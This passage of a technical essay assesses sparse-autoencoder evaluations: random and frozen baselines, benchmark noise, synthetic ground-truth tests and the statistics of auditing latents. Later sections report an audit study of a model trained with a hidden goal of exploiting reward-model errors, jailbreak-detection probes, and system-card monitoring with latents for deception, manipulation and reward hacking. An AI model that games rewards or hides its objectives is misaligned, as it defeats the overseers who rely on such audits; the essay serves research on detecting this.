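They argue that if the usual scores reflect meaningful learning, a fully trained SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. The table shows results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Uniform" means that all starting directions were equally likely. "Data-matched" means that the starting directions followed the covariance of real activation vectors, so these dictionaries already reflect where the activations vary most.

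| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, data-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
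| Frozen encoder, data-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure.

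The fully frozen decoder does clearly worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction and RAVEL. The unmodified model scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the trained SAE improves on it by 0.22 and the frozen decoder by only about 0.05. Across all comparisons, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 cases for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds, the remaining cases are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

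The BatchTopK results on two other sets of activations look similar at first, but in these tests the frozen decoder starts from data-matched directions and the other baselines start from uniform ones.

| Activations | Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Explained variance | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
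| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Probing, 1 latent | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | RAVEL | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Explained variance | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Probing, 1 latent | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | RAVEL | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

On RAVEL, all the SAEs in this table score close to 0.5. The baselines match the trained SAE because the trained SAE hardly does better than no intervention.

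The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss, because the frozen decoder achieves more than half of the trained SAE's gain over the best single entry of the raw activation vector, which scores 0.65 at layer 12 in SAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since some of the 73,728 will correlate with any concept by chance.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

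The strongest near-matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests. Let *r* be a latent's starting direction and *t* a target direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. Consider

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

This direction has length 1 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with *r*, so it satisfies the constraint, and 0.6 with *t*.

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even the best of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.09 with a given target. A similarity of 0.6 must therefore come from learning. A latent that starts at 0.09 can reach 0.67, just below the 0.7 threshold for a match in the training-seed experiments. The encoder is unconstrained.

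Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a given target is practically zero. This is right, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly at the target, not one that points largely towards it.

They also tried stricter limits. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction can still reach 0.31 with a target at right angles to that start. Under this limit, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while the scores for single-latent probing and RAVEL fell less, from 0.659 to 0.637 and from 0.728 to 0.681. This supports part of their criticism, because a good score on probing or RAVEL is evidently weak evidence that the decoder directions are accurate.

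### Encoder and decoder need different baselines

Sparse probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of an SAE from Gemma Scope, so that latents had each other's directions. For comparison, Chanin also scored an SAE with random weights and the same L0:

| SAE | Probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR, *N* = 10 | TPP, *N* = 10 |
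|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The right null baseline for probing and automated interpretation is a frozen random encoder, because freezing only the decoder still lets the encoder learn. This baseline scores lower than a trained SAE. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder exceeded 0.7 in automated interpretation, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

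However, even useless results can score well above zero on these measures. A judge that always answers "none" can get 0.71 in SAEBench's version of automated interpretation, so the 0.694 for random weights indicates no useful descriptions, and the original SAE scores only about 0.1 higher. Without the comparison, a reader might also mistake the random SAE's probing score of 0.744 for that of a weak but meaningful SAE.

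### A random model instead of a random SAE

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language, and compared them with SAEs on ordinary trained transformers. Across model sizes and layers, the two sets of latents had similar automated interpretation scores, and the usual quality measures were broadly similar too.

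A likely reason is that text itself has structure. A random transformer still gives similar vectors to different occurrences of the same word, so an SAE can find latents for particular words, and these latents are easy to describe. Automated interpretation can therefore detect a random encoder but not a random model. A high score is evidence that a latent responds to a pattern in the text, but not that the model has learned to represent that pattern. In the similar control by Gerasimov and colleagues, stability across training seeds did distinguish the random model from the trained one.

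### How much scores vary on the same SAE

Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations: automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The original version of probing uses five datasets, and a later one uses 113. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents and calculated how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be before the difference is reliable. With *s* for the standard deviation over the five runs, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs at the 95% level is

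$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor √2 enters because both scores are noisy. The *t* value of 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
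| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with ten latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. Automated interpretation scores are fairly stable because SAEBench averages them over 1,000 latents. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of single latents are much noisier.

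Averaging several runs for each SAE helps. By Chanin's formula, the smallest reliable difference falls to about 2.3*s* with three runs and 1.5*s* with five. (The paper gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

These thresholds also affect the comparison with frozen baselines. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029 in single-latent probing, which would be too small a gap to trust from one run each. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, but the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026, so part of the near-match may be noise.

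### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Scores for reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL improved during training. With *N* of 50 or more, TPP fell in all four SAEs and SCR mostly fell. At *N* = 10, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Taken at face value, the falling TPP and SCR scores would favour stopping training early.

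A falling score doesn't by itself prove that the measure is bad. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not disentanglement, so an SAE could in principle get worse at isolating concepts, for instance by splitting them among more latents. Results from data with known features make this explanation less convincing.

Most proposed improvements change an SAE only slightly, so the scores also need to distinguish similar SAEs, which is harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and calculated the share of each score's variation that came from the variant rather than the seed or checkpoint. This share would almost never exceed 20% by chance. Only seven of 34 scores exceeded that threshold: four basic measures such as explained variance, the 113-dataset probing with one latent and with five, and RAVEL. The average correlation between the scores' rankings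 was 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 for the similar variants.

### Rank correlations with the true features

To compare the measures with known features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity. The tests were artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether two features are active together. The table shows rank correlations between each test score and the two scores based on the true features.

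| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combined features | 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR | *N* = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | *N* = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | *N* = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | *N* = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | *N* = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

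These tasks use the 4,096 most common features, roughly the ones the SAEs have room for. As a control, Chanin repeated probing and TPP with rarer features, where a score shouldn't rise with the quality of the SAE. Probing mostly passed, as its correlations with MCC were between −0.41 and 0.23. TPP's correlation at *N* = 100 was 0.75, higher than the 0.46 for the common features. TPP may therefore respond to how latents mix features rather than how well they separate them.

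SCR looks acceptable at *N* = 10, but it failed a simpler check. Chanin built a perfect dictionary, with the 4,096 true directions as its decoder directions and the correct value for every latent. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. This may be partly because the test zeroes a fixed number of latents. Only one or two latents in a perfect dictionary carry the spurious feature, so most of the ten that the test zeroes don't carry it.

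Probing did best, but its accuracy on single features with 16 latents can't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. It was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also accepts a measure if it tracks either MCC or F1, but these two often disagree because F1 penalises latents that are active too often and MCC doesn't. As L0 increases, MCC tends to rise or level off while F1 falls in most designs. Part of the correlation between probing and MCC may therefore come from differences in L0.

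### Which scores survive

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, which seems right. That leaves reconstruction, sparse probing (preferably with 113 datasets), RAVEL's overall score and automated interpretation. Only sparse probing has done reasonably well when tested against known features. Automated interpretation and RAVEL haven't been tested this way, because synthetic vectors come without text or a language model to intervene on. Explained variance is the most repeatable score and distinguishes best between SAEs, but it can't measure coverage.

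All of these scores need a null baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen versions on the same data as any new SAE, preferably with several seeds, and comparing them with the new SAE on each score separately. An SAE that clearly beats a random encoder on probing and a frozen decoder on RAVEL has passed a modest but meaningful test.

A single latent can also be compared with a random baseline. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes replacing one latent's value, doing the same to randomly chosen other latents, and comparing the effects, with confidence intervals for both. The test case is a small network that forecasts share-price volatility, for which descriptions of the true quantities are available.

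### Why agreement with synthetic truth may not carry over

In the synthetic data, every feature has one direction and a strength. A real model may also represent concepts as shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, and a score that tracks MCC could still penalise an SAE for representing such a shape well. The synthetic tasks assume that a labelled concept is either a true feature or a simple combination of a few true features. Concepts such as sentiment may relate to a model's own units in a more complicated way.

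Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies are, so the designers of a synthetic dataset have to guess, and their guesses affect the results. Chanin repeated the analysis on three variants of the data in which features were active less often, more often or with more variable strength. Among the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the variants. For single-feature probing, the correlation with MCC was 0.90 and 1.00 on two variants but zero on the third, where MCC did not rise steadily with L0. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, and with so few, a correlation of 0.5 in either direction can easily arise by chance. This weakens both the evidence against SCR from its varying correlations and the evidence for probing from its high ones.

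Failing on synthetic data is more informative than passing. A measure that ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones has a defect that more realistic data are unlikely to fix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue similarly that SAE designs that fail under ideal conditions have little chance of working on real models. This reasoning holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways, such as how much the directions overlap. Success on synthetic data is an even less reliable guide to results on real models. TopK SAEs recovered nearly every feature when all features were equally common, but on Gemma-2-2B the gap between their frozen and trained versions was about the same as for other designs.

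## Auditing a latent space with partial automation

Benchmark scores help choose between SAEs, but anyone who relies on a particular dictionary also needs to know how many of its latents they can trust and what it leaves out. At five minutes per latent, one person would need about three years of full-time work to read all 73,728 latents of an SAE like the ones Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. In practice, software has to describe, score and rank all the latents, while people check a sample.

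### What software and people each decide

An audit built from the tests in the previous sections could have six stages:

| Stage | What software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Measures how often each latent is active and draws latents from every frequency band | Which texts to use and how many latents to draw from each band |
| Description | Describes each latent and scores the description on new texts | What counts as a failure, and whether a sample of the descriptions is right |
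| Counterexamples | Writes texts that fit the description, and others that narrowly miss it, and records which ones activate the latent | Whether the texts really fit or miss |
| Baselines | Repeats the scoring with shuffled descriptions, a random encoder and new draws of examples | How far above the baselines a latent must score |
| Interventions | Changes latents or inputs and measures the effects | Which effects are faults and which are expected consequences |
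| Missing concepts | Runs checklists, trains a second SAE and finds texts that the first one reconstructs badly | What belongs on the checklist, and whether several narrow latents together cover a concept |

People should define failure before they see any results, and the definition depends on what the latent will be used for. A latent that is active on every text about vaccines and on nothing else is good enough for finding such texts, even if steering with it also changes the tone of the output.

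Software can also rank the latents, for example by how much more active they are on harmful requests than on harmless ones. With 73,728 latents, a test that wrongly flags 1% of them will produce about 737 false alarms, so the auditor should rank the latents on one half of the data and check the top-ranked ones on the other. Those latents are a good place to look for problems, but the auditor needs a random sample of all the latents to estimate how common the problems are.

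### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that people check 200 randomly drawn latents and find no failures. If a share *p* of all latents fails, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>. This chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149$$

If no latents in the sample fail, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of all latents fail. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, that could still be about 1,100. One failure in the sample raises the limit to 2.35%, or about 1,700 latents.

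Doubling the sample only roughly halves the limit on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires checking 2,995 latents without finding a failure, and even then up to 73 latents in the full set could be bad.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never miss a failure. If they notice only 60% of bad latents, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean sample of 200 rises from 1.5% to 2.5%.

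### Correcting for the judge's errors

A language model can judge far more latents than people can, but it makes more mistakes. Let *g* be the share of latents that are good, *a* the share of good latents that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of bad latents that it wrongly accepts. The share it passes is then *q* = *ag* + *b*(1 − *g*), which gives

$$g = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

If the judge passes 84% of all latents, 95% of good ones and 40% of bad ones, then the share of good latents is *g* = (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80. Out of 1,000 latents, 800 are good, and the judge passes 760 of them along with 80 bad ones. Almost 10% of the latents that pass are therefore bad.

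The correction also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 judged latents, the pass rate has a 95% margin of about 2.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.55 turns this into 4.1 points for the share of good latents. The judge's error rates are also estimates. If the 40% comes from 100 bad latents that people identified, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 50%. The share of good latents would be 83% at the low end of that range and 76% at the high end.

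A simpler design doesn't use the judge's error rates. People check 100 random latents that the judge passed and 100 that it rejected. If the judge passed 84% of all latents, and people find that 90 of the first group and 25 of the second are good, the estimated share of good latents is 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.25, or about 80%. Checking only the passed latents would show how many bad ones the judge passed but not how many good ones it rejected.

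### How a rare latent escapes the sample

An overall failure rate can hide a high rate among rare latents. If a fifth of the latents are rare, a uniform sample of 200 contains about 40 of them, and finding no failures among those 40 only gives an upper bound of 7.2% on their failure rate. If the auditor instead sampled 100 rare and 100 common latents and found no failures, the bound would be 3% for each group. To estimate the overall rate from such a sample, the auditor has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of all latents.

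Sampling by frequency is still unlikely to find a single important latent. Suppose only one latent responds when the model is planning to deceive its user. A uniform sample of 200 has a 0.27% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require sampling about 70,000. If the latent belongs to a band of 2,000 rare latents and the auditor checks 100 of those, the chance is still only 5%. A better way to find it is to collect texts in which the model deceives someone and rank the latents by their activity on those texts, but the auditor must already suspect deception to do this.

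The audit data also have to activate the latent. If it is active on one token in ten million, a sample of a million tokens has a 10% chance of activating it at least once. Raising this chance to 95% takes about 30 million tokens, and collecting the 15 examples that SAEBench uses to write a description takes 150 million on average.

### Finding bias in image datasets

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, automated nearly every step of an audit that looks for bias in labelled image collections. They trained an SAE on the vision model CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures, without using the class labels. GPT-4o described the latents, but only to help people read the results. The method then sorts the latents for each class:

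1. Hide the part of each image where the latent is active and measure how much CLIP's confidence in the class falls. Then show *only* that part and measure how much confidence remains.
2. Combine the two results. Latents that score far above the average for the class count as part of what defines it, such as the shell of a sea turtle. The rest count as context.
3. Flag a context latent as a bias if its average activity on the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean of all context latents.

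On three benchmarks with known biases, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten test images that most strongly activated the latents for each bias and counted how many showed it. The share was 100% on two benchmarks, and other methods matched it. On the hardest benchmark it was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best alternative. The audit also found unlabelled biases, such as in ImageNet's images of leatherback sea turtles, where about 75% of the turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater.

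The method flagged 2.45 biases per class on average, but this doesn't measure how biased the datasets are. The threshold is relative to the other latents in the same class, so even a fairly balanced class will usually have some latents above it.

Choi and Lim also tested whether classifiers depend on these concepts. They split test images into four groups, by whether the latents for the class and those for its biases were strongly or weakly active, and measured the accuracy of 34 image classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both sets of latents were strongly active and lowest when both were weakly active. It was higher when only the class latents were strongly active than when only the bias latents were, so these classifiers seem to depend more on the object than on its usual setting.

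### Finding what image generators leave out

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared 10,000 real images with images that four generators made from their captions. They passed both sets through an SAE with 32,000 latents, trained on activations of the vision model DINOv2. To make the latents less dependent on the random seed, they required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

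Each latent received a score from 0 to 1 based on the difference in its average activity between generated and real images, where 0.5 means no difference. Concepts scoring below 0.1 counted as suppressed, and those above 0.9 as exaggerated. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Palm trees and wooden backgrounds were exaggerated.

The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those of its successor, 2.1, but at only 0.41 and 0.46 with those of two unrelated generators. Many of the gaps therefore seem to be specific to a family of generators. The SAE and the captions were the same for all four generators, so they alone can't explain these gaps.

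A concept can be suppressed because the caption omitted it, rather than because the generator failed to draw what the caption described. For example, a photo may show a bird feeder while its caption mentions only a garden. Bohacek and colleagues found that poor captions explain some of the differences between individual images. They also acknowledge that 10,000 images may miss rare concepts. A concept that appears in one image in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

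### Sorting units into valid, spurious and unexpected

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) audits the neurons of image classifiers, but its method also works for SAE latents. The method collects the image regions that most activate a neuron, converts them into vectors with a second model such as CLIP, and averages the vectors. CLIP can also convert text into comparable vectors, so software can check whether the neuron's average vector is closer to concepts that a person has listed as valid for a class or to concepts listed as spurious. A person then inspects the neurons that match neither list.

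To recognize the class "ox", a ResNet-50 classifier relied on valid concepts such as curved horns, but also on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test whether these spurious concepts affect its answers, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures without an ox. Pictures with one of the concepts rarely misled the classifier, but when a picture combined all three, "ox" was among its top five answers more than half the time. For each of 26 other classes, the classifier also relied on at least some spurious or background concepts.

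A second audit, of a skin cancer classifier, found neurons for red skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect a diagnosis. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images, but adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artificially added tints, plasters and rulers made the classifier much less sensitive to them. The audit had identified the problem but evidently missed some of the neurons behind it. This is a risk for any audit that assigns each unit one meaning based on its strongest activations.

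### Audits of language models

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a language model with the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the reward models that score answers during training. Four teams that didn't know the goal then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Sam Marks, who worked on the study, later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline for this task, so the result doesn't show that the teams needed an SAE.

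Planting faults is still useful because it can show how often an audit misses a fault that is present. A single planted goal gives little evidence about that rate. Even if an audit found nine of ten planted faults, its detection rate could be as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

AI developers now use SAEs in system cards, the assessments they publish with new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described experiments with SAE latents and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

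Two months later, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the card, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the output. According to *Section 4b*, from the same notes, software chose latents for a list of concerns, flagged the transcripts in the top 1% of activity, and clustered and filtered them. The later card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes a similar procedure for concerns including deception, reward hacking and distress.

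This procedure flags one transcript in a hundred no matter how the model behaves, so auditors can't learn about its behavior from the number of flags and have to read the flagged transcripts. They also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the latents missed.

### Whether SAEs are the right tool for known concepts

If an auditor already knows which concept to look for, a probe trained on labelled examples may work better than an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B. It tested whether having probes on SAE latents as an additional option alongside five standard methods improved results. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

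Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score when data was plentiful, and it didn't help when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong and did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". The best latent for it had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. An audit using only English text could not have revealed this.

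Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025 for recognising harmful requests. It trained probes with some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them with others. A linear probe on the activation vectors was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999. Single latents did worse. Probes on five or more latents nearly matched the activation probe on data like the training set but generalised less well to the new jailbreaks. Because of these and other results, the team moved away from research on improving SAEs.

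The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods, and the fix helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets with both SAEs and ordinary logistic regression.

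### What the probing results say about the latents

Marks objected that these experiments don't test whether an SAE has decomposed the activations correctly, because even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on a few latents might not generalize to new data any better than an ordinary probe. The DeepMind team responded that the large gap still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. The team also acknowledged that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent and that the linear probe might combine many weaker signals.

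The team also compared probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction with probes trained on the original vectors, which gives more direct evidence about coverage. The reconstruction probes scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new jailbreaks. So the SAE lost some information that mattered for this concept, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown it.

### The case for discovering unknown concepts

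Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results concern tasks in which someone names the concept in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful when the goal is to discover the concept. In one of their examples, researchers try to find out what makes people click on a headline by training an SAE on headlines, selecting the latents that predict clicks, and describing them. In an earlier study by Movva and colleagues, this method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or directly prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

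Such discoveries are relatively safe to use because researchers can check them without the SAE. If a latent suggests that headlines about surprise attract clicks, a person or a language model can label headlines for surprise and test the relationship directly. An unreliable latent then wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. However, researchers can run this check only on concepts they find through the SAE. If a concept has no latent, or its latent misses most of the relevant headlines, they may never think to test it.

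Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems, and most of the rest to controlling how a model reaches its answers when no data can isolate the unwanted part of that process. For example, someone who knows that a classifier of professions relies on gender could remove the latents for gender without any gender labels. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words worked well in this case, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

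The two sides have since moved closer. In the 2026 version of their paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge increasingly positive results for known concepts. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that future SAEs might be useful even if current ones are not. One researcher in the exchange with Marks expects SAEs to help generate hypotheses but is unsure whether they do this better than methods that don't need access to a model's internals.

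Anthropic's system cards combine both uses. A list of known concerns determines which latents to watch, and people then read the flagged transcripts for behaviour they did not expect. This is a sensible compromise, but it will not flag a transcript whose only unusual feature is a concept that nobody listed.

### What an audit cannot see

An audit of latents can find a concept only if the concept has a latent, occurs in the audit data and is something the judge can describe. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE. The DeepMind team's linear probe recognised harmful requests better than any single latent did, so an auditor looking for one latent for harmful requests could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the information.

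The audit data limit which latents people see and what they can learn about each one. A description that passes every test on web text may fail on conversations, code or another language. More web text won't reveal this, so the auditor has to include text from the situations in which people will use the model.

Failures of description are harder to recognise because they look like failures of the latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An audit that scored this description would probably have rejected a good latent. A latent that represents an intermediate step in the model's computation may have no description in terms of the text.

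These losses multiply. Suppose 60% of the concepts an auditor would care about have a latent, 63% of those occur in the audit data, and the judge describes 80% of the remaining ones correctly. The audit would then find about 30% of the concepts. Finding no bad latents in a sample of 200 wouldn't change this figure, because that sample contains only latents the SAE has learned.
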